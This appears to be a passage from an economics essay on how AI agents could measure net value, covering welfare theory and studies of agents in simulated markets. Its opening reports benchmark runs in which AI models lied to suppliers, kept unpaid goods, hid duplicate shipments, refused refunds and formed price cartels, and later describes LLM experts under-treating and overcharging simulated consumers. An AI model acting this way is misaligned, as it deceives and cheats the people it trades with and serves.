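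Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results for three models from September 2026 and compares them with two others. The company counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

| Model | Average balance after a year alone | Conduct in solo or competitive runs |
|---|---|---|
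| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

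Most of the lies to suppliers concerned prices. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested but not been given. The competing supplier matched the false price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept selling stock that it had promised to withdraw, and Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

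The model that never lied earned the most, so a high score didn't require dishonesty. The table can't show whether lying helped the other models, because they differ in many other ways. An end to price-fixing also can't explain why Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, because these balances come from solo runs, with no rivals to collude with.

The cartels were not always stable. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, which broke the deal but gave customers cheaper drinks.

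An agent scored on total surplus would have gained nothing from the soda lie, because the total surplus between a given supplier and the machine's owner is the same whether the can costs $1.00 or $1.35. But the agent would also have had no reason to tell the truth unless it considered later effects. The lie would reduce total surplus later if suppliers stopped believing quotes and honest buyers could no longer use real ones to get a better deal.

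In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon Labs has also let models start real businesses and compete for profit. Fifteen businesses listed in early December 2026, including a translation service and a seller of funeral programmes, had made 12 sales between them. All fifteen were losing money, with losses totalling $2,742. A business can lose money and still create value, because its customers' surplus doesn't appear in its accounts. But if their spending reflects real costs, customers would have to have gained an average of more than $228 per sale, beyond the price they paid, for the fifteen together to have created any value so far. Some of the spending may still pay off, since new businesses often lose money at first. A position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2026 also discusses loss-making businesses run by agents.

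### Experts who can cheat their customers

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, came close to testing a surplus goal directly. They simulated a market for credence goods, which are services such as repairs or medical care where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs, so the customer has to trust the seller.

Four experts compete for four consumers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 plays all eight. Each consumer has a problem that is equally likely to be small or big, and only the experts know which it is. Solving it is worth $10 to her. A cheap treatment costs the expert $2 and solves only a small problem. An expensive treatment costs $6 and solves either kind. Each expert posts a price for each treatment. After seeing the prices, a consumer can either stay out of the market and receive $1.60 or choose an expert, whose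 treatment and bill she must accept.

An expert can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem (under-treatment) or the expensive one for a small problem (over-treatment). It can also give the cheap treatment and bill for the expensive one (overcharging). The price cancels out of the combined income of expert and consumer, as it did in the $70 sale, so the total depends only on the treatment:

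| What the consumer gets | Small problem | Big problem | Average | Four consumers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right treatment | $8 | $4 | $6 | $24 |
| Always the expensive treatment | $4 | $4 | $4 | $16 |
| Always the cheap treatment | $8 | −$2 | $3 | $12 |
| No treatment | $1.60 | $1.60 | $1.60 | $6.40 |

The best possible total is therefore $24 per round. Overcharging has no separate row because it only moves money from the consumer to the expert.

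Erlei and Meub tested three legal settings. In the first, experts could over-treat, under-treat or overcharge consumers. In the second, verifiability, consumers could see which treatment they had received, so experts could not overcharge. In the third, liability, experts had to solve the consumer's problem, so they could not under-treat.

In theory, even selfish experts can reach $24 in the last two settings. With verifiability, an expert can charge $3 for the cheap treatment and $7 for the expensive one. It then earns $1 either way, so it has no reason to choose the wrong one. Consumers who understand this will prefer that expert to one with unequal margins. Under liability, competition should push the higher price down to $5. Experts then always bill for the expensive treatment, but they give the right one because it costs them less. With no rules, the predicted outcome is a price of $3,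 cheap treatment for everyone and a total of $12.

The experts' goals differed by a single line of instructions. Default experts received no goal, and self-interested experts were told to maximise their own payoff. Inequity-averse experts were told "You only care about fairness between yourself and Player B", where Player B is the consumer. Efficiency-loving experts were told "Your only objective is to maximize the total payoff of yourself and Player B."

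The last of these is total surplus. It differs from net value creation in one case: if the expert takes the goal to cover only its own customers, it gets full credit for a customer whom an equally honest rival would have served just as well. The setting was also an easy one for a surplus goal, because the experts knew that solving a problem was worth exactly $10 and no outsiders could be harmed. Few real sellers know the value of their work so exactly.

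#### One round

The researchers first ran 50 single-round markets for each combination of goal and legal setting. With no rules, default and self-interested experts always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price, which averaged $7 to $8. No consumers came to them. A consumer who paid $7 for a treatment that works half the time would have lost $2 on average. Inequity-averse experts mostly planned to be honest, but they charged about $8 for the expensive treatment and got no customers either. Efficiency-loving experts charged an average of $2 for the cheap treatment and $6 for the expensive one, and they attracted almost all consumers.

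Verifiability helped less than the theory predicts because GPT-5.1's consumers responded to price levels and ignored what the margins implied. Default experts charged about $4 and $7, which gave them a larger margin on the cheap treatment. Every consumer came, and the experts planned to cheat them. Inequity-averse experts charged $6 and $8, which split the gains from an honest treatment equally, but no consumers came. Consumers could not see the experts' goals, so an expert's good intentions did not make up for prices that looked high.

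Under liability all consumers took part, whatever the experts' goal. Default and self-interested experts still overcharged, but this affected only who got the money.

#### Sixteen rounds

Erlei and Meub then let the same eight agents trade for 16 rounds, with 15 markets per condition. They left out liability, which had already solved the problem. Prices fell over the first few rounds and most consumers entered, but default and self-interested experts kept cheating. The figures below are per-round averages for the whole market when there were no rules and consumers could not recognise experts from one round to the next. Consumers' income includes the $1.60 for staying out.

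| Experts' goal | Consumers who took part | Big problems under-treated | Average price paid | Consumers' income | Experts' income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 77% | 100% | $4.66 | $6.4 | $8.2 | $14.6 |
| Self-interested | 67% | 100% | $3.95 | $10.0 | $5.2 | $15.2 |
| Inequity-averse | 100% | 2% | $4.37 | $22.2 | $0.0 | $22.2 |
| Efficiency-loving | 100% | 6% | $3.43 | $24.9 | −$3.3 | $21.7 |

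The goal had a very large effect on honesty. Human experts in an earlier laboratory version of this market under-treated 73% of big problems, so one line of text determined whether GPT-5.1 was more or less honest than people. The effect was not specific to the surplus goal, because the fairness goal reduced under-treatment at least as much. Erlei and Meub tested one model and one wording of each goal, and Fish and colleagues' results suggest that other wordings could give different numbers. Neither experiment shows how an agent would behave if its developer had trained the goal into it.

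Repeated trade did little to stop experts from cheating. In some markets, consumers could recognise individual experts and avoid those who had failed them. When the experts in these markets were self-interested and there were no rules, consumers earned only $0.87 each per round, though they could have had $1.60 by staying out of the market. They kept returning because the prices were low.

Some of the income figures need care. If half of all problems are big and experts under-treat nearly all the big ones, total income can't average much more than $12. Yet it averaged $20.2 in markets where consumers could recognise default experts, who under-treated 87% of big problems. Either small problems came up far more than half the time in those runs, or the figure contains an error. Comparisons between individual conditions are therefore less reliable than the overall gap between kinds of expert.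 Across all the 16-round conditions, total income averaged about $13 with default or self-interested experts and $21.5 with the other two kinds, roughly as expected from the treatments they chose.

#### Honest experts who lose money

The efficiency-loving experts treated consumers well but lost money. An honest mix of treatments costs $4 on average to provide, and consumers paid only $3.43. Consumers received $24.9 per round, more than the $24 that a perfectly run market would have produced for consumers and experts combined, and the experts covered the difference.

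The efficiency goal equals v − c, the treatment's value to the consumer minus the cost of providing it. Under-treating a big problem reduces this by $6 and over-treating a small one reduces it by $4, so the goal gives an expert a strong reason to choose the right treatment. But it puts almost no limit on the price. In Fish and colleagues' market, a surplus goal would set the price at cost, because every increase drives some buyers away. In the expert market, each consumer buys one treatment or none, so all prices at which she still comes to the expert satisfy the goal equally well, including prices that bankrupt the expert.

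The expert even has some reason to set a price near the bottom of that range. A consumer who stays out reduces the pair's total by $4.40 on average, the difference between $6 and $1.60, while a price cut leaves that total unchanged and makes her less likely to stay out. If the expert counts only its own customers, it also counts undercutting an honest rival as a gain, although this adds nothing to the market's total.

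The goal does not fully explain these experts' behaviour. Overcharging leaves v − c unchanged, so a strict surplus maximiser would be indifferent to it, yet they overcharged only about 7% of the time. GPT-5.1 may have taken the instruction as a cue to be generous to the customer, which would also help explain the low prices. If so, some of the good behaviour came from how the model interpreted the instruction rather than from maximising surplus, and a system that followed the goal more literally might overcharge more often.

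With verifiability, efficiency-loving experts made a small profit rather than a loss, about $0.31 each per round when consumers could not recognise them, and the market's total rose to $23.5. Inequity-averse experts roughly broke even when there were no rules and consumers could not recognise them, and made about a dollar each per round in the other conditions. The market's total with these experts was nearly as high, even though they gave the expensive treatment for a quarter to two-fifths of small problems.

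Erlei and Meub point out that selling at a loss is not sustainable in a real market. Their simulated experts could do so for all 16 rounds because nothing forced them to close. A real clinic whose agent set these prices would eventually run out of money, and its patients would then lose the surplus too. Requiring the expert to at least cover its costs would prevent this but still leave the agent a wide range of prices.

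## Costs and benefits to people outside the deal

Erlei and Meub's market had no outsiders, but most real trades affect someone else too. Suppose the smoke from making the item in the $70 sale does $75 of harm to a neighbour's garden. The $60 surplus then becomes a $15 loss:

net value = (v − c) − harm = ($100 − $40) − $75 = −$15

The buyer and seller can't fix this by haggling over the price.

### Charging for the harm

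In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Arthur Pigou argued that the state should tax activities that harm outsiders and subsidise those that benefit them. The tax should equal the marginal harm, meaning the harm from one more unit. A $75 charge raises the seller's cost to $115, which is more than the buyer would pay, so the sale does not happen. A buyer willing to pay $130 would still get the item, and that sale would have a net value of $15. If a $20 filter would stop the smoke, the seller would buy it rather than pay $75, and the original sale would go ahead with a net value of $40. Whoever sets the charge needs to know only the size of the harm, because the traders use their own costs and values to decide whether to trade and whether to prevent the harm.

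Subsidies work the same way. If a tree costs $40 and is worth $35 to a homeowner, she won't plant it, even if her neighbour would get $15 of enjoyment from the shade. A $15 subsidy makes planting worthwhile for her, and the two neighbours together gain $10 after subtracting the cost of the subsidy.

Ronald Coase objected to this approach in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He argued that harm is reciprocal: the smoke costs the neighbour $75, but stopping the sale costs the buyer and seller $60. One of his examples was a London confectioner whose machinery had disturbed nobody until a doctor built a consulting room next to his kitchen. Both men contributed to the problem, and the total is higher if the one who can avoid it more cheaply does so, rather than the other. If the neighbour could avoid all the smoke's harm by spending $10, a seller facing a $75 charge would still buy the $20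 filter, which wastes $10.

Coase's alternative was to let the parties bargain. If the neighbour has a right to clean air, the traders would have to pay her at least $75 for permission, and they have only $60 to offer. If the seller has a right to make smoke, the neighbour can pay the traders something between $60 and $75 to call off the sale. The sale does not happen in either case, though who holds the right determines who pays whom. Economists call this result the Coase theorem. It requires clear rights and costless bargaining, and Coase considered costless bargaining very unrealistic.

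### What cheap bargaining changes

AI agents make that assumption less unrealistic. A human negotiator has limited time, but Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent is limited mainly by computing power, so it can start early, run many negotiations at once and keep them going for months. Tomašev and colleagues describe two assistants that want the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One gives way, and the other pays it for the concession. This is a Coasean bargain over a conflict too small for two strangers to negotiate themselves.

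Easy communication helps less when the harm is spread over many people. Suppose the smoke costs 75 households $1 each and the seller has the right to make it. The households could stop the sale by paying 80 cents each, but each does best if the others pay. Suppose instead that every household has a veto and the buyer values the item at $140. The sale is worth making, but each household could refuse to agree until it got most of the gain. Faster agents do not remove the incentive to let others pay or to hold out, and people can instruct their agents to be stubborn.

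The neighbour also knows better than anyone else how much the smoke bothers her, so her agent has a reason to exaggerate. Easier bargaining could create new harms too. If sellers have the right to make smoke, an agent could write to thousands of households and offer, for a fee, to cancel plans it never had. Some victims cannot bargain because they are not yet born or do not know what is making them ill, so someone has to estimate the harm to them.

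### Subtracting pollution from an industry's output

Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011), in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, made such an estimate for every American industry. They compared each industry's value added with the damage from its air pollution in 2002. The calculation has five steps:

1. The official inventory gives the emissions of six pollutants from about 10,000 sources.
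2. A model of wind and atmospheric chemistry predicts the resulting pollution in each county.
3. Population counts by age show who breathes it, and medical studies supply the expected number of extra deaths and illnesses. The model also covers crops, timber, buildings and visibility.
4. Each effect gets a value in money.
5. The researchers add one ton of one pollutant at one source and run the model again. The increase in national damage is the price of that ton. They repeat this for every pollutant and source, multiply each price by the tons emitted, and add up the results for each industry.

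The most important number is the value assigned to a death, which Muller and colleagues set at $6 million. They based this largely on how much extra pay people require for dangerous work. If 10,000 workers each want $600 more a year to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying, they receive $6 million in total for one expected death. The main estimate converts the $6 million into a value per year of life, so an old person's death counts for less than a young person's.

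Total damage came to $184 billion. In seven industries it clearly exceeded value added:

| Industry | Damage ÷ value added | With $2 million per life | With $6 million at every age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid waste combustion | 6.72 | 2.31 | 16.75 |
| Oil-fired power | 5.13 | 1.77 | 13.06 |
| Sewage treatment | 4.69 | 1.64 | 12.09 |
| Coal-fired power | 2.20 | 0.78 | 5.63 |
| Stone quarrying | 1.89 | 0.76 | 4.47 |
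| Marinas | 1.51 | 0.53 | 3.84 |
| Other petroleum and coal products | 1.35 | 0.48 | 3.34 |

Coal-fired power did the most damage, $53 billion, and 94% of that came from early deaths. Its value added was about $24 billion, or roughly −$29 billion after subtracting the damage. If each life is valued at $2 million, only three industries still do more damage than they add in value. The ranking of industries barely changes, so the method is better for identifying the worst polluters than for deciding whether an industry creates value on balance.

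The damage figure values every ton at the harm from one more ton, so a ratio above 1 shows that the industry pollutes too much at present. It does not show that the country should close the industry, and the American Economic Association's *Executive Summary* of the paper explicitly rejects that reading. If power companies had to pay for the harm, they would clean up and charge more for electricity. Muller and colleagues estimate that an efficient limit on sulphur dioxide alone would cut damage by about $30 billion a year.

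Value added also differs from surplus. In the $70 sale, the seller's value added is $55, so subtracting $75 of harm gives −$20. If the buyer would have paid $150, the net value of the sale is $150 − $40 − $75 = $35, but the figure based on value added is still −$20. Electricity and sewage treatment are worth far more to most customers than they cost, and the table omits that extra value.

If a polluter already pays for permits or a pollution tax, Muller and colleagues subtract the payment from the damage, because the firm's costs include it. An agent that does similar sums should do the same. For example, if the price of an item includes $30 of tax on $75 of harm, a shopping agent should add only the remaining $45 to the price when it calculates the total cost.

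### The newest accounts, and the price of a ton

In *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, Muller (2026) applied the same method to the electricity that AI runs on, estimating the damage from powering about 2,800 data centres. In 2025 they used around 250 terawatt-hours, between 5% and 6% of American electricity, and caused an estimated $24.6 billion of damage, about 5% of the industry's contribution to GDP. In North Dakota the damage was more than five times the industry's contribution to the state's GDP, and in Wyoming about twice. These state ratios partly reflect where statisticians record the output. California, for example, accounts for 37% of the industry's GDP but only 2% of the damage.

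AI was responsible for about $3.7 billion of the damage, assuming it uses 15% of the electricity. If AI raised GDP by even 0.5%, its share of the damage would be only 2.4% of the gain. The national figures work out at about 10 cents of damage per kilowatt-hour, which an agent could add to its computing costs. But Muller assigns each data centre the average emissions of its regional grid. Net value creation depends on which power plants run because of the extra demand, and these may be dirtier or cleaner than average.

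About $20 billion of the damage comes from greenhouse gases, so the total depends heavily on the shadow price of carbon, which is the estimated dollar harm from emitting one more ton. Muller uses the Biden administration's figure of $190 per ton of carbon dioxide. Using that administration's earlier figure of about $50 cuts total damage to $9.9 billion. Academic estimates are higher than both. Frances Moore and colleagues (2024) combined many published studies and found an average of $283. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, by Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig (2024), estimates more than $1,000.

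The table below applies these prices to Muller's data centres, which emit roughly 105 million tons a year, and to a sale that creates $60 of surplus and emits half a ton.

| Price per ton of CO₂ | Damage from data centres | Share of the industry's GDP | Net value of the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $9.9 billion | 2% | $35 |
| $190 | $24.6 billion | 5% | −$35 |
| $283 | $34 billion | 6% | −$81.50 |
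| $1,000 | $110 billion | 20% | −$440 |

An agent with a net value goal would make this sale at the first price and refuse it at the other three. The disagreement is partly about how much warming harms the economy and partly about how much weight to give later harm. At a discount rate of 3% a year, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $52 today, and at 2% it counts as $138. Measurement can't settle which rate is right, because that depends partly on how much people today owe to people in the future.

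Governments don't reliably supply a stable number either. In January 2025, President Trump disbanded the group of agencies that had produced the American carbon figures. Britain still publishes a carbon value (£260 per tonne for 2025, under guidance issued in 2021), but it measures the cost of meeting the country's climate targets, which equals the harm from a tonne only if the targets are exactly right.

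The US Environmental Protection Agency has also ended its long practice of putting money values on the effects of fine particles and ozone, according to *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* in Issues in Science and Technology. The agency said its earlier figures gave the public a "false sense of precision". The criticism has some basis, since estimates for the same year can differ widely. *Toward the Measurement of Net Economic Welfare* puts air pollution damage in 2002 at $480 billion, while the 2011 paper puts it at $184 billion. But an agent that relied on official values and found none would count the harm as zero, which is less accurate than either estimate.

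### Effects that only move prices

When pollution harms someone, nobody receives what the victim loses. Other effects on outsiders work through prices. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, found that data centres bring lasting gains in local employment but also raise house prices and, later, electricity prices. If a house that would have sold for $300,000 sells for $310,000, the buyer loses $10,000 and the seller gains $10,000, so the total is unchanged. Economists call this a pecuniary externality. An agent that counted the buyer's loss as harm but overlooked the seller's gain would find harm in almost every purchase, because buying something slightly raises its price for others.

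A worker who loses her job to an AI agent is a harder case. Suppose a firm pays a bookkeeper $50,000 a year and replaces her with an agent that does the same work for $5,000 of computing. The firm gains $45,000. The effect on the total depends on what happens to her:

| What the bookkeeper does next | Firm's gain | Her loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds an equally good job at once | $45,000 | $0 | $45,000 |
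| Takes a job that pays $30,000 | $45,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Has no work for a year, with free time worth $4,000 to her | $45,000 | $46,000 | −$1,000 |

The table assumes that her pay in any new job equals the value of what she produces there. An agent that dismissed her lost wages as a price effect would record a $45,000 gain in every row, while one that counted her whole $50,000 salary as harm would record a $5,000 loss in every row. Both are wrong because the total depends on what her time is worth in its next best use.

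The evidence suggests that the first row is often too optimistic. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, 1993) found that experienced workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their employers cut back still earned about 25% less several years later than they would otherwise have done. The economy has changed since then, and AI could make the next job either easier or harder to find. But an agent should not assume that losses like these are zero just because they do not appear in its principal's accounts.

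Price effects can also reduce total value when markets already have other flaws, as Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (1986). In an ideal market, people buy until one more unit is worth exactly its price, so a small price change that makes them buy slightly more or less does no further harm. But if people can't insure against a risk, or lenders can't tell good borrowers from bad ones, one more unit may be worth much more than it costs. A price change that leads people to buy less then reduces total value.

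For example, a firm has borrowed $80 against shares worth $100, and its lender requires shares worth 1.25 times the loan. Trading agents elsewhere sell the same shares, and the price falls by 10%. The firm's $90 of shares now supports a loan of only $72, so it has to repay $8. To find the money, it cancels an $8 repair that would have been worth $12. The lower share price transfers money from sellers to buyers, but the cancelled repair is a net loss of $4. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a much larger version, in which a crash among AI agents spreads to the rest of the economy. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have triggered a sudden collapse in American share prices.

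Greenwald and Stiglitz's result means that an agent can't safely ignore every price effect, but calculating them all would require a model of the whole economy. A workable compromise would be to treat price effects as transfers by default and make exceptions for well-known market flaws, such as forced sales by borrowers, long unemployment, or business stealing from rivals whose prices are above cost.

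### Teaching agents with a tax

Developers can also charge learning agents for their effects on others and let them adapt, without asking each agent to estimate the harm. Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, trained a central "tax planner" to do this. Their agents learn by trial and error, and each tries to maximise its own reward. At every step:

1. The planner observes the state of the game and what every agent has just done.
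2. It sets a tax rate for each agent and a share of the collected taxes for each agent to receive.
3. Each agent learns from its reward after tax.
4. The planner learns from the sum of all the agents' original rewards, so it comes to prefer taxes that raise the total.

If r is an agent's reward, θ its tax rate and δ its share of the taxes collected, then

reward after tax = r − θr + δ × (all taxes collected)

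The planner also pays a penalty if taxes and payments do not roughly balance over a game.

One test was a game called Escape Room. An agent that opens the door earns 10 points, but the door works only if enough other agents pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1 point. The best total is 9 with two agents and 8 with three, two of whom must pull the lever. Ordinary selfish learners failed because none of them would pull the lever. With the planner, agents quickly learned to finish the game in a single step, and the planner took points from the agent that opened the door and gave them to those that pulled the lever.

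In the other game, Cleanup, agents earn a point for each apple they pick, but apples stop growing if waste builds up, and cleaning earns nothing. The planner brought pairs of agents close to the best possible total. With five agents, it also outperformed the other methods Hua and colleagues tried at that size. In one five-agent game, one agent became a full-time cleaner, two picked apples full-time and two did some of each. The planner taxed the pickers heavily and paid the cleaner.

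Hua and colleagues' theoretical definition of the ideal tax is flawed because it can set the tax too low to stop a harmful sale. They define the tax as the fall in the group's total when an agent departs from the best action. The smoky $70 sale lowers the total by $15, but a $15 tax would leave the buyer and seller with a $45 gain, so they would go ahead. Pigou's tax would stop them because it equals the $75 of harm to others. The experiments do not depend on the definition, because the planner learns which taxes work without calculating the ideal one.

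The practical obstacle is that a regulator of real markets has less information than the planner. The planner observes every action and reward, and the harm it has to correct is measured in points that other agents fail to earn. A regulator sees prices and sales but not consumer surplus, and much of the harm falls on people outside the system. The experiment is also much simpler than an economy with millions of agents, since it has only five agents, which can replay the game thousands of times. Hua and colleagues' next goal is a decentralised version.

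### Where a charge is not enough

People can't put a price on a harm they don't know about. Manufacturers sold CFCs, the gases in old refrigerators and spray cans, for more than forty years before chemists realised in 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. An agent in 1960 that added up every known cost would have judged CFCs safe and recommended them. The best an agent can do is avoid assuming that a new, hard-to-recall product is harmless just because it has no known harms.

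An agent that rounds small harms down to zero can miss harm spread across many people. If it ignores effects below one cent per person, it counts nothing when a million people each lose a thousandth of a cent, although the total is $10. Rounding is easy to fix, but thresholds are harder because they can mislead even a perfectly accurate agent. Suppose a lake can absorb the waste from 100 boats and 150 boats use it. The fish die, and they would still die if any one boat stayed away, so each boat's marginal harm is zero even though the boats together kill the fish. If copies of the same AI model run all 150 boats, they will probably reason the same way and all go out. They would do better to consider what happens if every agent like them makes the same choice.

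The lake also shows when a fixed limit can work better than a charge. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman compared the two for a regulator who does not know exactly how much it costs firms to cut pollution. With a charge, the regulator knows what firms will pay per unit but not how much they will emit. With a limit, the regulator knows how much they will emit but not what it will cost them. Let c be how steeply the cost of cutting one more unit rises as firms cut more, d how steeply the harm from one more unit rises as they emit more, and σ² the regulator's uncertainty about costs. Then, approximately,

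advantage of a charge over a limit = σ²(c − d) / 2c²

A charge is better when c is larger than d. Carbon dioxide is the usual example, because it stays in the air for so long that one year's emissions hardly change the harm from the next ton. A mistake in the amount emitted in one year therefore does little harm, while a limit that is too strict could be expensive to meet.

A limit is better than a charge when harm rises steeply. Suppose a regulator charges $10 per barrel of waste, expecting firms to release 90 barrels into a lake that can absorb 100. Filters turn out to cost more than the regulator thought, so the firms release 120 barrels and pay the $1,200 they owe. The waste kills the lake, and the money can't restore it. A limit of 100 barrels would have saved the lake, though the firms would have spent more on filters. If the regulator isn't sure how much the lake can absorb, it should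 set the limit lower still.

AI agents strengthen the case for limits on irreversible harm, because many of them can exploit a charge that is too low before anyone corrects it. An agent can keep to a shared limit on pollution only if it knows, before releasing a barrel, how many barrels the others have already released. That requires a common count, such as a fixed stock of permits.

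## Adding gains and losses across people

Nearly everything an agent does, even a purchase that slightly moves a price, leaves someone worse off. An agent that made only Pareto improvements would therefore do very little. To do more, it needs a rule for when some people's gains justify other people's losses.

### The compensation tests

Nicholas Kaldor proposed such a rule in 1939, and Hicks (1939) adopted it in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*. A move from situation A to situation B passes Kaldor's test if, once in B, the gainers could compensate the losers so that nobody is worse off than in A and someone is better off. The gainers don't actually have to pay. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which gave people cheaper bread at the landowners' expense. He called whether to compensate the landowners "a political question" (quoted in Feldman, *Kaldor-Hicks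 compensation*).

A second version, named after Hicks, comes from a 1940 article. A move from A to B passes the Hicks test if the losers could not do better by paying the gainers to stay in A.

If the seller who charges $95 and serves only one of two buyers cuts the price to $60, the first buyer gains $35, the second breaks even and the seller loses $15. This isn't a Pareto improvement, but it passes both tests. The first buyer could pay the seller $20 and still be $15 ahead. The seller could not gain by paying her the $35 she would want for giving up the price cut, because the cut loses the seller only $15.

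Because compensation is hypothetical, some thefts also pass the test. If the buyer in the $70 sale takes the item without paying, she gains $100 and the seller loses $40, so she could compensate the seller and keep up to $60. Glick, Lozada and Bush (2024) make this point in *Antitrust's Normative Economic Theory Needs a Reboot* with the example of a car stolen from a dealer. An agent that looked further ahead might not steal, since sellers who expect theft buy locks or stop producing, but whether it respected property would then depend on its forecast of these effects.

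### A move that passes in both directions

In *A Note on Welfare Propositions in Economics* (1941), Tibor Scitovsky used a diagram to show that a move and its reversal can both pass Kaldor's test. The philosopher Jules Coleman later gave a simple numerical example, which Just, Schmitz and Zerbe restate in *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2012). Suppose an agent runs a small farm for Ann and Ben, and each would rather have one loaf and one cheese than two loaves or two cheeses.

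| | Ann has | Ben has |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 2 loaves | 1 cheese |
| Plan B | 1 loaf | 2 cheeses |
| Plan B, if Ben gave Ann a cheese | 1 loaf, 1 cheese | 1 cheese |
| Plan A, if Ann gave Ben a loaf | 1 loaf | 1 loaf, 1 cheese |

The move from A to B passes the test because, under plan B, Ben could give Ann a cheese, which would leave her better off than under plan A and him no worse off. But the move back to A also passes, because under plan A Ann could give Ben a loaf. An agent that made every change that passed the test would switch between the plans forever, recording an improvement each time and wasting any resources used in switching.

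Just and colleagues argue that such reversals hardly matter in practice. They show that when what the economy can produce stays fixed, a reversal requires an inferior good, something people buy less of as they get richer. If that changes, a reversal requires two options that each allow more of one good and less of another. Even then, they say, a planner can usually adjust the scale of a project and find something better than either option. For example, if the farm can use the land for one loaf to make one cheese instead, the agent can give Ann one of each and leave Ben's cheese alone, which beats plan A outright. This reply is fairly convincing for governments that design their own projects, but less so for an agent choosing between two suppliers' fixed offers.

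Their argument doesn't solve another problem with ordinary goods. People often demand more to accept a loss than they could pay to prevent it, because paying makes them poorer. In an example adapted from Glick and colleagues, a polluting factory would earn $14 million. The residents would need $20 million to accept the pollution but could pay at most $10 million to stop it.

| Test | Factory closed: should it open? | Factory open: should it close? | Result |
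|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldor | No, $14 million can't cover $20 million | No, $10 million can't cover $14 million | It stays as it is |
| Hicks | Yes, residents can't pay $14 million to prevent it | Yes, the owner can't pay $20 million to prevent it | It opens and closes forever |

Under Kaldor's test, the outcome depends on where the agent starts, which a firm could exploit by opening the factory before asking the agent to evaluate it. Under the Hicks test, the agent keeps reversing its decision. *Why Economists Should Support Populist Antitrust Goals* (Glick, Lozada and Bush, 2022) describes a competition authority that uses the Hicks test to break up a monopoly, then allows it to re-form, and repeats this endlessly.

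An agent can avoid these loops by giving every option one score, measured from a fixed starting point. But someone has to choose that starting point, and a different choice can reverse the ranking.

### Longer loops and impossible payments

Scitovsky's own remedy was a double test, which allows a move only if it passes Kaldor's test and the reverse move fails it. This stops an agent from going back and forth between two options. But W. M. Gorman showed in *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics* (1955) that every move in a chain can pass the double test without the chain as a whole being an improvement.

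In the following example, each plan produces goods that Ann and Ben can divide in only two ways. The numbers rank the outcomes for each person, with higher numbers better, and can't be compared between people.

| Plan | Actual division (Ann, Ben) | Other possible division (Ann, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 5 | 6, 2 |
| B | 3, 3 | 2, 6 |
| C | 5, 1 | 4, 4 |

B passes against A because B's other division, (2, 6), is better for both people than A's actual one, (1, 5), and neither of A's divisions is better for both than B's actual one, (3, 3). C likewise passes against B, because C's other division, (4, 4), is better for both than (3, 3). But A also passes against C, because A's other division, (6, 2), is better for both than C's actual one, (5, 1), so the agent returns to A.

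Paul Samuelson proposed a stricter test in 1950. B counts as better than A only if, for every way of dividing what A offers, some division of what B offers would be better for everyone. This test can't produce loops, but it often leaves options unranked, including every pair of these three plans. An agent that relied on it would have to choose between them on other grounds.

Robin Boadway found another problem in 1974. People's gains and losses in money can add up to a positive number even when the winners cannot compensate the losers. Glick and colleagues illustrate this with two people who share 156 apples and 100 bananas. The initial division is Pareto efficient, so a compensation test should reject any other division of the same fruit. A policy then moves 64 apples and 60 bananas from one person to the other, and market prices settle at about $0.445 for an apple and $1 for a banana. At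 these prices, the winner would pay up to $96.48 for the policy and the loser would need $80.29 to accept it, which adds up to a net gain of $16.19.

But if the winner paid the full $96.48 and the loser received $80.29, together they would want to buy 196 apples when there are only 156. They would also leave 34 bananas unsold. The $16.19 gain is the value of those 34 bananas minus the value of the 40 apples they would be short. The calculation treats prices as fixed, but paying the compensation would change them.

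This result is common. Blackorby and Donaldson (1990), in *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations*, reviewed the problem and argued against using such sums at all. As Feldman describes their findings, when an economy moves from one efficient situation to another, the sum is never negative, and it is generally positive if relative prices change and people respond by buying different things. The same is true of the move back, so an agent scored on this sum could shift wealth from one group to another and back, and report a gain both times. A single shopping agent doesn't move prices enough for this to matter, but millions of copies that all switch products at once might.

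The unit of measurement can also determine whether a policy shows a net gain or a net loss, as Kjell Arne Brekke showed in 1997. Suppose a policy takes an apple from both Ann and Ben and gives each of them a banana. Ann considers an apple worth four bananas, and Ben considers a banana worth four apples. Measured in apples, Ben gains 3 and Ann loses 0.75, which is a net gain. Measured in bananas, Ben gains 0.75 and Ann loses 3, which is a net loss. If they could trade, they would settle on a common price and the two measurements would agree. The problem is therefore most serious for things that people can't trade individually, such as clean air, and an agent that counts externalities has to value many of those.

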